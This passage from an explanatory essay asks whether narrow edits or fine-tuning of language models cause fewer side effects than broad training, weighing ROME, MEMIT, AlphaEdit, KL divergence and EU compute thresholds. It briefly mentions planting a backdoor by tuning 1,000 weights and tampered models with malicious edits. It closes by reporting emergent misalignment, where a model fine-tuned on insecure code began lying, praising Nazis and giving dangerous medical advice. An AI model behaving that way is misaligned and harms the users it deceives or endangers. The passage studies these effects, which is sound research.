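3. The developer can locate the target. For a weight edit, this means finding the responsible weights, and the premise fails if edits at the chosen site work no better than edits elsewhere. Fine-tuning needs no such map because gradient descent decides which weights to move. The training examples must then single out the fault, and they have failed to do so if the model learns something broader from them.

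4. The developer can detect failure and side effects in time. A model that passed every test after its correction and did serious harm months later would count against this. Aneurysm repair had a problem of this kind, with some repairs failing years after the operation.

5. A larger intervention remains possible afterwards, and is no worse for the delay. This looks safer for models than for patients because a developer can keep a copy of the original weights. It would still be false if the narrow correction hid the fault from later tests, or if the model had already done irreversible damage by the time the developer escalated.

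If the first two premises always held, the narrow intervention would simply be better, and the fifth would be unnecessary. If the first holds only sometimes, the fourth and fifth can still support a policy of starting small, checking, and escalating when necessary, which is the kind of policy the colon cancer trials tested. But a developer who can't detect failure won't know when to escalate, so the fourth premise matters most when the first is in doubt. The third matters mainly as a reason to believe the first two. If a method worked well and did little damage without anyone knowing where the fault was, the developer wouldn't need to locate it.

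### Reaching the target does no damage

Wickham argued for keyhole surgery on the grounds that surgeons injure patients on the way to the target. Editing a neural network causes no comparable injury, because the weights sit in a file and a program can overwrite any one of them, however deep in the network, without changing the rest. By Hesse's standard, this is an essential difference for any argument that starts from keyhole surgery, because the benefit of keyhole surgery comes from a smaller wound, which has no counterpart in a model.

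Changing a model's weights causes harm when those weights also affect other outputs. A weight that contributes to a false answer about one city may also contribute to true answers about many others, and changing it then affects all of those answers. The closest surgical parallel is the laser operation for epilepsy, which could not spare verbal memory because it targeted the hippocampus itself.

Trials that varied extent, such as SHAPE, are therefore more relevant to AI models than trials that varied access. The suspected causes of the LACC result, such as gas in the abdomen and spilled tumour cells, have no obvious counterpart in a model either. Rubin's explanation applies better to models, because a developer who changes only a few weights may also misjudge how far the fault extends.

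This leaves a gap in the argument. Surgeons can measure the extent of an operation in centimetres of tissue or by naming the structures they removed. Developers have at least four ways to measure the size of a change to a model, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another.

### Counting weights and measuring how far they move

The simplest measure of a change's size is the number of weights changed. Zhang and colleagues used it when they planted a backdoor by tuning 1,000 weights. This count doesn't show how far each weight moves, and it can depend on the number format used in training. Earlier researchers had argued that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, while supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced this pattern in their own models to bfloat16, a compact format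 that rounds so heavily that many small adjustments were lost. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

A second approach is to measure the size of the change. A developer can add up the absolute changes to all the weights, or count changes more heavily if they strongly affect the model's outputs. A related measure, rank, counts the independent directions in which a matrix of weights has changed. A rank-8 adapter changes a matrix in at most eight.

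Size in this sense can be a poor guide to how much a change affects behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*. If both are 1, the output equals the input. Setting *a* to 1,000 and *b* to 0.001 leaves the output unchanged, even though one weight has grown a thousandfold. If the developer instead keeps *a* at 1 and changes *b* from 1 to −1, every output changes sign. Large networks allow many offsetting changes like the first. Rank is also an unreliable guide, because rank-one adapters have been enough to produce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour.

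### Measuring the shift in behaviour

The third measure ignores the weights and compares what the two models do. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives each possible answer *y* the probability *P*(*y*), and the changed model gives it *Q*(*y*), then

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) ln(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all the answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

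Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the original model gives "yes" with probability 0.9. After a change, the probability falls to 0.8. The divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04 nats.

If the probability falls to 0.1 instead, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats.

The probability moved eight times as far in the second case, but the divergence is nearly fifty times as large.

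KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. If the original model sometimes gave an answer that the changed model never gives, KL(*P*‖*Q*) is infinite, while KL(*Q*‖*P*) can still be small. This makes KL(*P*‖*Q*) awkward to use when a developer wants to eliminate an answer. Any successful correction must change behaviour on the prompts where the fault occurs, so a large divergence there is not necessarily a side effect.

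KL divergence is useful here because it may predict side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues studied *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some models learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from another source. Others learned by reinforcement learning, producing their own answers and receiving a reward only for correct ones. The researchers tried many training settings for each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the older abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them, most sharply in mathematics.

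To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues designed a much smaller experiment that they could run hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and tracked its performance on clothing. For the digits, any answer of the right parity was correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labeled "0", "2", "4", "6" or "8". Reinforcement learning left the network free to choose among the correct answers, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the training data determined the choice. In one version, the network was taught to answer "0" for every even digit and "1" for every odd one.

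The researchers then tested how well various measures of the change predicted forgetting. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | KL, original model first | 0.96 |
| | KL, changed model first | 0.93 |
| | Total variation (half the summed absolute differences) | 0.80 |
| | Straight-line (L2) distance | 0.56 |
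| Weights | Squared changes, weighted by their effect on outputs | 0.58 |
| | Spectral norm (the largest stretch the change can cause) | 0.58 |
| | Summed absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Internal activity | Straight-line (L2) distance | 0.55 |
| | Summed absolute changes | 0.52 |

KL divergence on the digit task predicted almost perfectly how much performance on the clothing task fell, whichever training method was used. The size of the weight changes was less reliable, since large changes sometimes caused no forgetting and small ones sometimes caused a lot. Rank could not explain the differences because every method produced full-rank changes. Measuring outputs was not enough to predict forgetting well, since straight-line distance between the output probabilities did no better than the best weight measures.

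This correlation could have a hidden common cause, so the researchers also manipulated the divergence directly. For each picture, they calculated the probabilities closest to the network's own that allowed only correct answers. Suppose the network, shown a 4, answers "4" with probability 0.3, "0" with probability 0.1, and some odd digit with probability 0.6. The closest correction drops the odd digits and scales up the rest, giving "4" a probability of 0.75 and "0" a probability of 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from these probabilities caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Much of the damage from ordinary supervised fine-tuning therefore came from requirements unrelated to the goal, such as answering "0" to every even digit, and this damage is the closest parallel in these experiments to access trauma.

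The same mathematics sets a minimum size for a correction. If the original model gives acceptable answers to a prompt with probability *p*, a model that always gives acceptable answers must differ from it by at least −ln *p* nats, measured by KL divergence with the changed model as the first argument. A fault that appears in 10% of answers needs a shift of at least about 0.11 nats, while one that appears in 99% needs at least 4.6. By this measure, some faults have no small correction, much as a surgeon can't remove a large tumour by taking out a small piece of tissue. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward settles on the successful model closest to the original. Real neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the theorem helps explain a tendency but doesn't guarantee that result in practice.

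### How far the KL result extends

In the language models, R² was 0.71, lower than in the digit experiment but still substantial. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in their estimates. They could not explain why a larger shift on the new task would damage old abilities, and they did not test frontier models.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in score on other tasks, including two tests of safety behaviour. They too found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. When a Llama model with eight billion weights learned the general knowledge task, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on other tasks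 by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points with no average drop on other tasks. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Squaring this gives about 0.27, the share of the variation that a straight line would account for. This figure isn't strictly comparable with 0.71, which comes from a curve.

The detailed results for the two smallest models suggest that divergence tracks forgetting less reliably across tasks than within one. The six runs on instruction following rank in the same order by divergence as by forgetting. Across tasks, however, one model shifted by 70.6 nats while learning arithmetic puzzles by reinforcement learning and lost nothing elsewhere. Another shifted by only 3.0 nats while learning general knowledge by supervised fine-tuning and lost 14 points. Divergence adds up over the word fragments of an answer, so differences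 in answer length may be part of the reason. The order sometimes fails within a task too. With a second version of supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge, the model that had lost 14 points shifted three times as far, 9.2 nats, but lost slightly less, 11.9 points.

A developer could therefore use KL divergence to choose between two corrections of the same fault, but should not expect any fixed number of nats to be safe. Chen and colleagues say reinforcement learning has the advantage because the model keeps training on its own current answers. Removing the explicit penalty on KL divergence made little difference in most of their experiments. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting when they had the model generate fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new behaviour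 was far enough from anything the model already did.

Both teams were teaching models new skills. Correcting a fault is similar but not identical, and the side effects that matter most may be rare. If a change leaves 9,999 prompts untouched and shifts one by 5 nats, the average divergence is 0.0005 nats, so the change would look tiny even if that one prompt triggered something dangerous.

Average scores can hide changes too. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, describe a measure that compares two models question by question and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form,

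κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose a model answers 80% of two-option questions correctly both before and after a correction. Two independent models of that accuracy would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. If the two versions agree on 92%, then κ = (0.92 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.75. Accuracy is unchanged, but the model's answers to 4% of the questions have changed from right to wrong. Zhang and colleagues devised their consistency score because they were also concerned that individual answers could change while accuracy stayed the same.

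### Compute as a legal measure

The fourth measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make the change. European regulators use it to decide when a company that modifies someone else's AI model takes on a provider's legal duties for the modified version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the indicative threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model.

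The Commission chose a relative threshold because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. For a model of fixed size, the threshold is therefore about a third of the original data. A company that modified a model trained on 15 trillion word fragments would reach it only after training on about five trillion more. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

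A compute threshold is practical for a regulator because companies can usually estimate their compute without testing the model. But compute measures the effort behind a change and is a poor guide to the result. Nearly every narrow intervention falls far below the threshold, whether it fixes one false fact or makes the model dangerous. The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. The Commission's guidelines are not binding on companies, but it bases its enforcement on them.

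Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing for the Commission's own research centre, preferred to start with the model's behaviour. They proposed scoring the original and modified models on a set of broad capabilities and adding up the absolute differences. Compute, quantity of data and number of weights changed could replace this test only after experiments had shown that they predict its results. The relationship would probably vary between methods, and it would also depend on the direction of the change, since adding knowledge to a model is much harder than removing it. They saw no guaranteed way to predict the effects of a change beforehand for deep learning in general, including fine-tuning and most editing and unlearning.

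Pacchiardi and colleagues' choice of broad capabilities makes sense for deciding whether a model has become a new product, but less so for judging a correction, where a single bad side effect may matter more than the total. If four capabilities each fall by one point, the sum is the same as when one falls by four points and the others don't change. They also considered using the largest single difference, which would distinguish these cases, but rejected it because it doesn't add up neatly over successive modifications.

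In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold but also requiring a company that modifies a model to check for major new risks. Finding one would normally make the company a provider, however little compute it had used. They point out that a small amount of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, so a modification can't be shown to be harmless by its compute, the number of weights changed or the size of the dataset. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data would usually pass the check, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The check is weaker when harmless-looking data has unexpected effects, because it relies on someone recognising the risk from the data and the intended use. The company would have to test the modified model to find those effects.

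## Where a fact is stored and what an edit to it disturbs

The third premise of the argument from surgery is that the developer can locate the target. A single fact is the simplest target for testing this premise. It has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Lionel Messi plays for FC Barcelona", and a researcher can easily check which object the model gives. An edit keeps the subject and the relation but changes the object, here to "Inter Miami".

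The best-known method for editing a fact stored in a model is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It looks for the place where the model recalls the fact, then changes the weights there. Many later methods use the same two steps.

### Causal tracing

Most language models pass text through a stack of layers. Each word fragment has its own list of numbers, called a hidden state, and every layer adds two contributions to it. Attention adds information from other fragments, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of processing each fragment separately.

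Meng and colleagues designed *causal tracing* to find which hidden states matter for recalling a fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes the procedure as a comparison of three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "Lionel Messi plays for" and gives the correct answer with some probability. The researcher records every hidden state.

2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Lionel Messi". This removes information about the subject, so the probability of the correct answer usually falls.

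3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but resets one hidden state to its value from the clean run. If the correct answer returns, that state carried information the model needed.

The score for each hidden state is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

recovery = (*P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)) / (*P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)).

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, the restoration recovers 0.4 of the 0.7 that was lost, or about 57%. Causal tracing is roughly the reverse of a brain surgeon's functional mapping, since it corrupts the whole subject of the prompt and looks for the one spot whose repair brings the answer back.

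Repeating the third run for every fragment and layer produces a map, which typically has two bright areas. One is in the late layers, at the position where the model is about to produce its answer. The other is in the early to middle layers, at the last fragment of the subject ("Messi"), and comes mainly from the MLPs. Meng and colleagues took this second area to be where the model recalls the fact.

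The map is rather coarse. Restoring a single layer's MLP contribution has little effect, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. Park and Jo used a window of ten, nearly a third of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B.

### The ROME edit

ROME treats one matrix of weights in an MLP, *W*, as a memory. The matrix receives a *key*, a list of numbers representing the subject, and multiplies it by the weights to produce a *value*, which carries what the model retrieves about that subject. To edit a fact, the developer

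1. uses causal tracing to choose a layer;
2. runs the model on the prompt and records the key *k*\* at the last fragment of the subject;
3. uses gradient descent to find a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new object when it replaces the old value;
4. changes *W* so that *k*\* now produces *v*\*.

Gradient descent changes no weights here, since it only searches for *v*\*. The last step is a direct calculation, which Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, give as

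*W*(new) = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

The first bracket, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, is the correction for the edited key. The rest of the added term determines how much of that correction applies to every other key. The matrix *C* summarises which keys are common in a large sample of text, and its inverse reduces the edit's effect on them.

The change has rank one, the smallest rank a change can have, but correcting one fact can slightly alter every weight in the edited matrix. In GPT-2 XL, that matrix contains about ten million of the model's 1.5 billion weights.

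MEMIT, a successor from the same group, edits many facts together and divides the change among several layers. For a single layer, the change is

Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹,

where each column of *K* is the key of one edited fact and each column of *R* is the correction it needs. Here *C* acts as a brake. A larger *C* protects existing associations more strongly but also holds back the edits.

### Why an edit reaches other facts

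A memory with only two dimensions is enough to show how side effects arise. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, give a simplified version of the ROME formula that leaves out *C*:

*W*(new) = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) *k*\*ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*k*\*).

Let *W* be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. Suppose the developer wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the rows of the new matrix are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

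| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the correction received |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 60% |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so the edit doesn't affect it. The key (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the same direction as the edited key, so it receives 60% of a correction meant for a different fact. In this simplified formula, the share depends only on how much a key overlaps with the edited one.

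Some overlap is hard to avoid, because a space with 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model represents far more features than that. Researchers call this shared representation *superposition*. It means that one neuron can contribute to several unrelated features. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, point out that switching off such a neuron removes its contribution to all of them. They therefore leave the neuron active and change what it adds to the hidden state, although this change also applies wherever the model uses the neuron.

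The matrix *C* reduces the spread but can't eliminate it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, prove a lower limit for any change that gives the edited key its full correction *R*. If Σ is the average of *kk*ᵀ over ordinary keys, the average squared disturbance to those keys is at least

‖*R*‖² / (*k*\*ᵀΣ⁻¹*k*\*).

ROME's formula reaches this minimum when *C* is proportional to Σ. The size of the minimum depends on where the fact's key lies. Suppose ordinary keys have an average squared length of 9 along one axis and 1 along another. For a key of length 1, the minimum disturbance from a given correction is nine times as large if the key lies on the first axis as it is if the key lies on the second. Some facts are therefore harder to edit cleanly than others, even with the best formula of this kind.

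Small overlaps also add up. Suppose keys have 10,000 entries and point in random directions, so that two of them typically overlap by about 1%. If the corrections are equal in size and unrelated, *n* edits disturb a fact that wasn't edited by about √(*n*/10,000) of one full correction. That is 10% after 100 edits and 50% after 2,500. Real keys cluster, so edits could disturb facts in a crowded area much sooner.

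### Whether tracing finds the right place to edit

The test for the third premise is whether edits at the located site work better than edits elsewhere. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that the layer causal tracing identifies does not predict which layer is best to edit. An edit can work well in a layer that seems to have little to do with recalling the fact.

Park and Jo examined the same question in diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over several steps, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. They moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared how well the edits worked with the traced importance of the same layers. In LLaDA, the rank correlation was 0.98, so traced importance predicted edit success very well. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where the traced effect had faded.

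Dream's low correlation probably doesn't mean that causal tracing located the fact wrongly, since two other methods of locating it had correlations of 0.98 with causal tracing in that model. The tracing appears to have correctly identified where Dream recalls facts, but the developer could also intervene elsewhere. Park and Jo chose the layers for all their models by trying them out.

Tracing was a better guide to which position in the sentence to edit. In DiffuLLaMA, another diffusion model, edits succeeded 96% of the time at the last fragment of the subject, 65% at the first fragment, 33% just after the subject, and never at the answer position. In the much smaller DiffuGPT-m, however, the traced effect peaked at the first fragment of the subject, but edits worked best at the last.

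An edit made in a good location can still fail. Park and Jo's edits to LLaDA worked for 92% of facts when the new answer was one fragment long, but for only 27% when it was four fragments long. Edits to Llama 3, a left-to-right model, worked for 89% of the same four-fragment facts. An edit meant to make LLaDA answer "trance" might produce "dance", with only the second half right. The edit had been fitted to a completely blank answer, and it often stopped working once the model had filled in part of the word. When Park and Jo fitted edits in the same location to partly completed answers as well, success on four-fragment answers rose to 73%.

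#### Rewording and later training move the target

The traced location can depend on how a question is worded. Benz and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, to trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are single examples, and averages over many facts will be steadier, but a developer correcting one fact has to choose a layer for that fact.

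They also found a sign that an edit may bypass the old fact instead of revising it. When the unedited model completed "Elon Musk was born in", a fragment associated with South Africa first entered its ten most likely continuations at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had updated the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at a similar depth to the old one. This too is a single case, in a model from 2019, but it fits Hase's result, because an edit that creates a new route to an answer needn't be made where the old answer was stored.

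The location can also move during further training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, repeatedly located the parts most responsible for a task while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The important attention parts changed a lot, even when the model had been good at the task from the start, while the important MLP parts changed much less.

Chen and colleagues then compared training 800 parts chosen by localisation with training 800 chosen at random. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the located parts did not do substantially better than the random ones, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer parts. A control with random weights had also made targeting seem less important in the toxicity edit by Wang and colleagues.

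Localisation may work better for facts, since models seem to store them mainly in MLPs. When Chen and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge, the model got 73.6% of the test questions wrong after they trained the located parts and 71.6% wrong after they trained random ones. Training the located parts also preserved slightly more of the model's other ability (45.7% against 44.1%). Both advantages are small for a method meant to find the right place. The third premise seems partly true for facts and weaker for skills that depend on attention, which is a bad sign for attempts to locate something as diffuse as a misaligned disposition.

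### Consequences that an edit misses

An edit to one fact may also fail to update other facts that follow from it. Roi Cohen and colleagues studied these consequences, which they call *ripple effects*, in 2024. For example, if an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also identify him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They found that the editing methods of the time did not make these further changes consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

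The two-dimensional example helps to explain why. ROME attaches the new fact to a key for its subject, "Messi". The question "Who plays for Inter Miami?" has a different subject and therefore a different key. If the two keys barely overlap, the edit leaves the old answer in place, just as the edit in the example left (0, 1) unchanged. An edit spreads to facts with similar keys, so it can change unrelated facts and leave its direct consequences out of date.

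Reducing the spread therefore doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse if some of the spread was reaching the right facts. The developer could edit each consequence separately, but would first have to list them all, and each extra edit has its own side effects. Retraining on current text has an advantage here, because articles written after Messi's transfer also mention the stadium and the squad.

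### Collapse under repeated edits

Occasionally, a single edit ruins a model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to tell GPT-2 XL that China is in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Two other false edits, about Sri Lanka and Germany, did no visible harm. Earlier researchers had found that such collapses happen when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, as "China" was. In these cases, the denominator of the ROME formula becomes extremely small and the change to the weights extremely large. Both quantities were about a thousand times outside their normal range, so a developer can detect the problem before using the model.

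Gradual damage is harder to avoid. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 500 successive edits, each teaching it a longer passage instead of a short fact, and tested three simple language abilities after every 100. With two existing methods, AnyEdit and RECT, accuracy was close to zero after the first 100 edits. With a third, MOSE, the model had lost much of its accuracy by 200 edits and nearly all of it by 500. In one of the tests, the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers.

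Editing a short fact does less damage, but the results are still poor after many edits. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) used several methods to make 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct. The edits came from CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false facts. CounterFact is a demanding test of side effects because it also includes questions about neighbouring facts, which have a different subject but the same relation and original answer. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which gives an average score on five general tests.

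| | Edit succeeds | Edit succeeds when reworded | Other answers unchanged | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

ROME was designed for single edits, so its failure is unsurprising. LocFT-BF and KLOD are forms of fine-tuning that train one matrix on all the facts together. LocFT-BF succeeded on almost every edit but changed nearly all the neighbouring answers, which a developer who tested only the edited facts would have missed.

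Jeong and colleagues' own method, KLOD, stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%. It also penalises KL divergence from the original model, both in the probabilities of the other possible answers and in the model's predictions within the prompt. On questions about neighbouring facts, the final model diverged from the original by 1.1 nats at the answer, compared with 10.1 for LocFT-BF and 13.9 for ROME. This is further evidence that limiting the shift in a model's outputs limits side effects. But KLOD still changed more than half of the neighbouring answers, and its edits carried over to reworded questions less often than LocFT-BF's.

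### AlphaEdit and the limits of protection

AlphaEdit, introduced by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, tries to protect other facts directly. The developer collects keys for knowledge that should stay the same and finds the directions at right angles to all of them, called the null space. The method allows changes only in those directions. In theory, the protected keys return exactly the same values as before the edit.

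The two-dimensional memory shows what this protection costs. Suppose the developer again edits (1, 0) but protects (0.6, 0.8), the key that previously received 60% of the correction. The only direction left is (0.8, −0.6). The smallest change along it that fully corrects (1, 0) adds the matrix

(−1, 1)ᵀ (1, −0.75).

The protected key now receives none of the correction, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But the key (0, 1), which the ordinary edit left alone, receives −75% of it, and the total change to the weights is 25% larger. If the developer protects (0, 1) as well, the edit becomes impossible because no direction remains for it. Real models have thousands of dimensions and therefore much more room, but protecting more facts still leaves less room for edits.

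Suresh and Hariharan repeated the main AlphaEdit experiments and largely confirmed the published scores. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer to the old one in 99.3% of cases, and in 93.4% when the question was reworded. But it preferred the right answer about neighbouring facts in only 69.0% of cases, down from 89.5% before editing. AlphaEdit's theoretical guarantee does not prevent this drop because it covers only the keys in the protected sample.

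They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer.

| | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A score near 50% is about what random guessing between the two answers would give. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the protected space had filled up by 5,000 edits. GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with this, since 5,000 more edits should not repair a damaged model, and they leave open the possibility that the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. All four models also fell to almost the same score at the same point, which could indicate a fault in those runs.

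The evidence that very long sequences of edits damage a model is stronger than the evidence for a threshold at 5,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses the right requests also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of the edits concerned refusals.

Some of the damage may begin earlier. After only 2,000 edits, when the probability scores still looked excellent, the edited models often generated incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable bug in the original text-generation code. They replaced that code, which brought the unedited models closer to their published scores but did not fix the edited ones. They could not determine whether the remaining fault was in the software or in the models.

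AlphaEdit's results also vary between models. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently. On Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8% of edits succeeded, but Jeong and colleagues reported that none of 3,000 succeeded on the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second experiment used a stricter measure of success and a different version of the model, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. A developer can't assume that an editing method will work on a new model because it worked on a related one.

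#### ManiEdit and edits outside the weights

ManiEdit, the method proposed by Liu and colleagues, relaxes part of AlphaEdit's prohibition by allowing changes in directions that ordinary text uses, with a heavier penalty the more often text uses them. It strictly protects only earlier edits. It also chooses keys that lie away from the most heavily used directions, which lowers the minimum disturbance.

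After the same 500 long edits that ruined the other models, the ManiEdit model scored 94.2% on film reviews, compared with 93.8% before editing. Its score was unchanged on a second test and fell by about one point on the third. The edits themselves were less successful. On one set of passages, the model's answers scored 39 out of 100 for overlap with the target text's wording, although they were closer in meaning. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit, so we can't tell which of the two holds up better on the same task. Each ManiEdit edit also takes up some directions that later edits can't use, so the space for further edits still shrinks.

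An edit can also leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) train a small separate network that supplies a new internal representation of an edited person or thing. A program checks each prompt for the name and swaps in the new representation only when it finds a match. Prompts without a match go through the original model, so the edits have no side effects on them. The method handled 10,000 edits at once while preserving general abilities. Its weakness is the name check, since a question about "the captain who won the 2022 World Cup" may not trigger an edit filed under "Messi".

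### Whether edits last

Developers often keep training a model after correcting it, and the correction may not survive. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned an edited GPT-2 XL in four ways, using data unrelated to the edits. The model generally lost more of the edited facts than of the facts it had learned in pretraining. Editing had already reduced its recall of the pretraining facts from 100% to about 80%, but fine-tuning barely lowered it further. This counts against the first premise, since a fact learned in pretraining seems to last better than the same kind of fact added by an edit.

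Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, examined the problem more widely, in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The losses varied greatly. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, 93.2% of the edits worked. Training a low-rank adapter on commonsense reasoning questions reduced this to 50.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions reduced it to 24.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning barely affected 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, whose success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.7%.

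AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the null space is the cause. AlphaEdit protects other facts by placing new ones in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, but this may also let later training overwrite those directions without making its own results worse.

Freezing the edited layers during later training might help preserve the edits, but the evidence conflicts. Wen and Zhang edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers after the fortieth. The edited facts survived just as well as the original ones. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training the whole model. The two teams used different editing methods and training data, and their results don't explain why they disagree.

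The fragility of edits is useful when an edit is malicious, because a company that downloads a tampered model may remove some of the false facts just by fine-tuning it. But a developer who wants a correction to last has to retest the edited facts after every later round of training and repeat the edits that have disappeared.

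## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

After editing a fact, a developer can check related facts for unintended changes, but a fault of behaviour has no obvious set of related behaviours to check. If a model flatters its users or writes careless code, the developer will usually correct it by training on better examples. The second premise of the argument from surgery, that a narrow intervention does less harm elsewhere, then depends on what the model learns from those examples, which is sometimes much more than they contain.

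### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for ordinary programming help, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without warning the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

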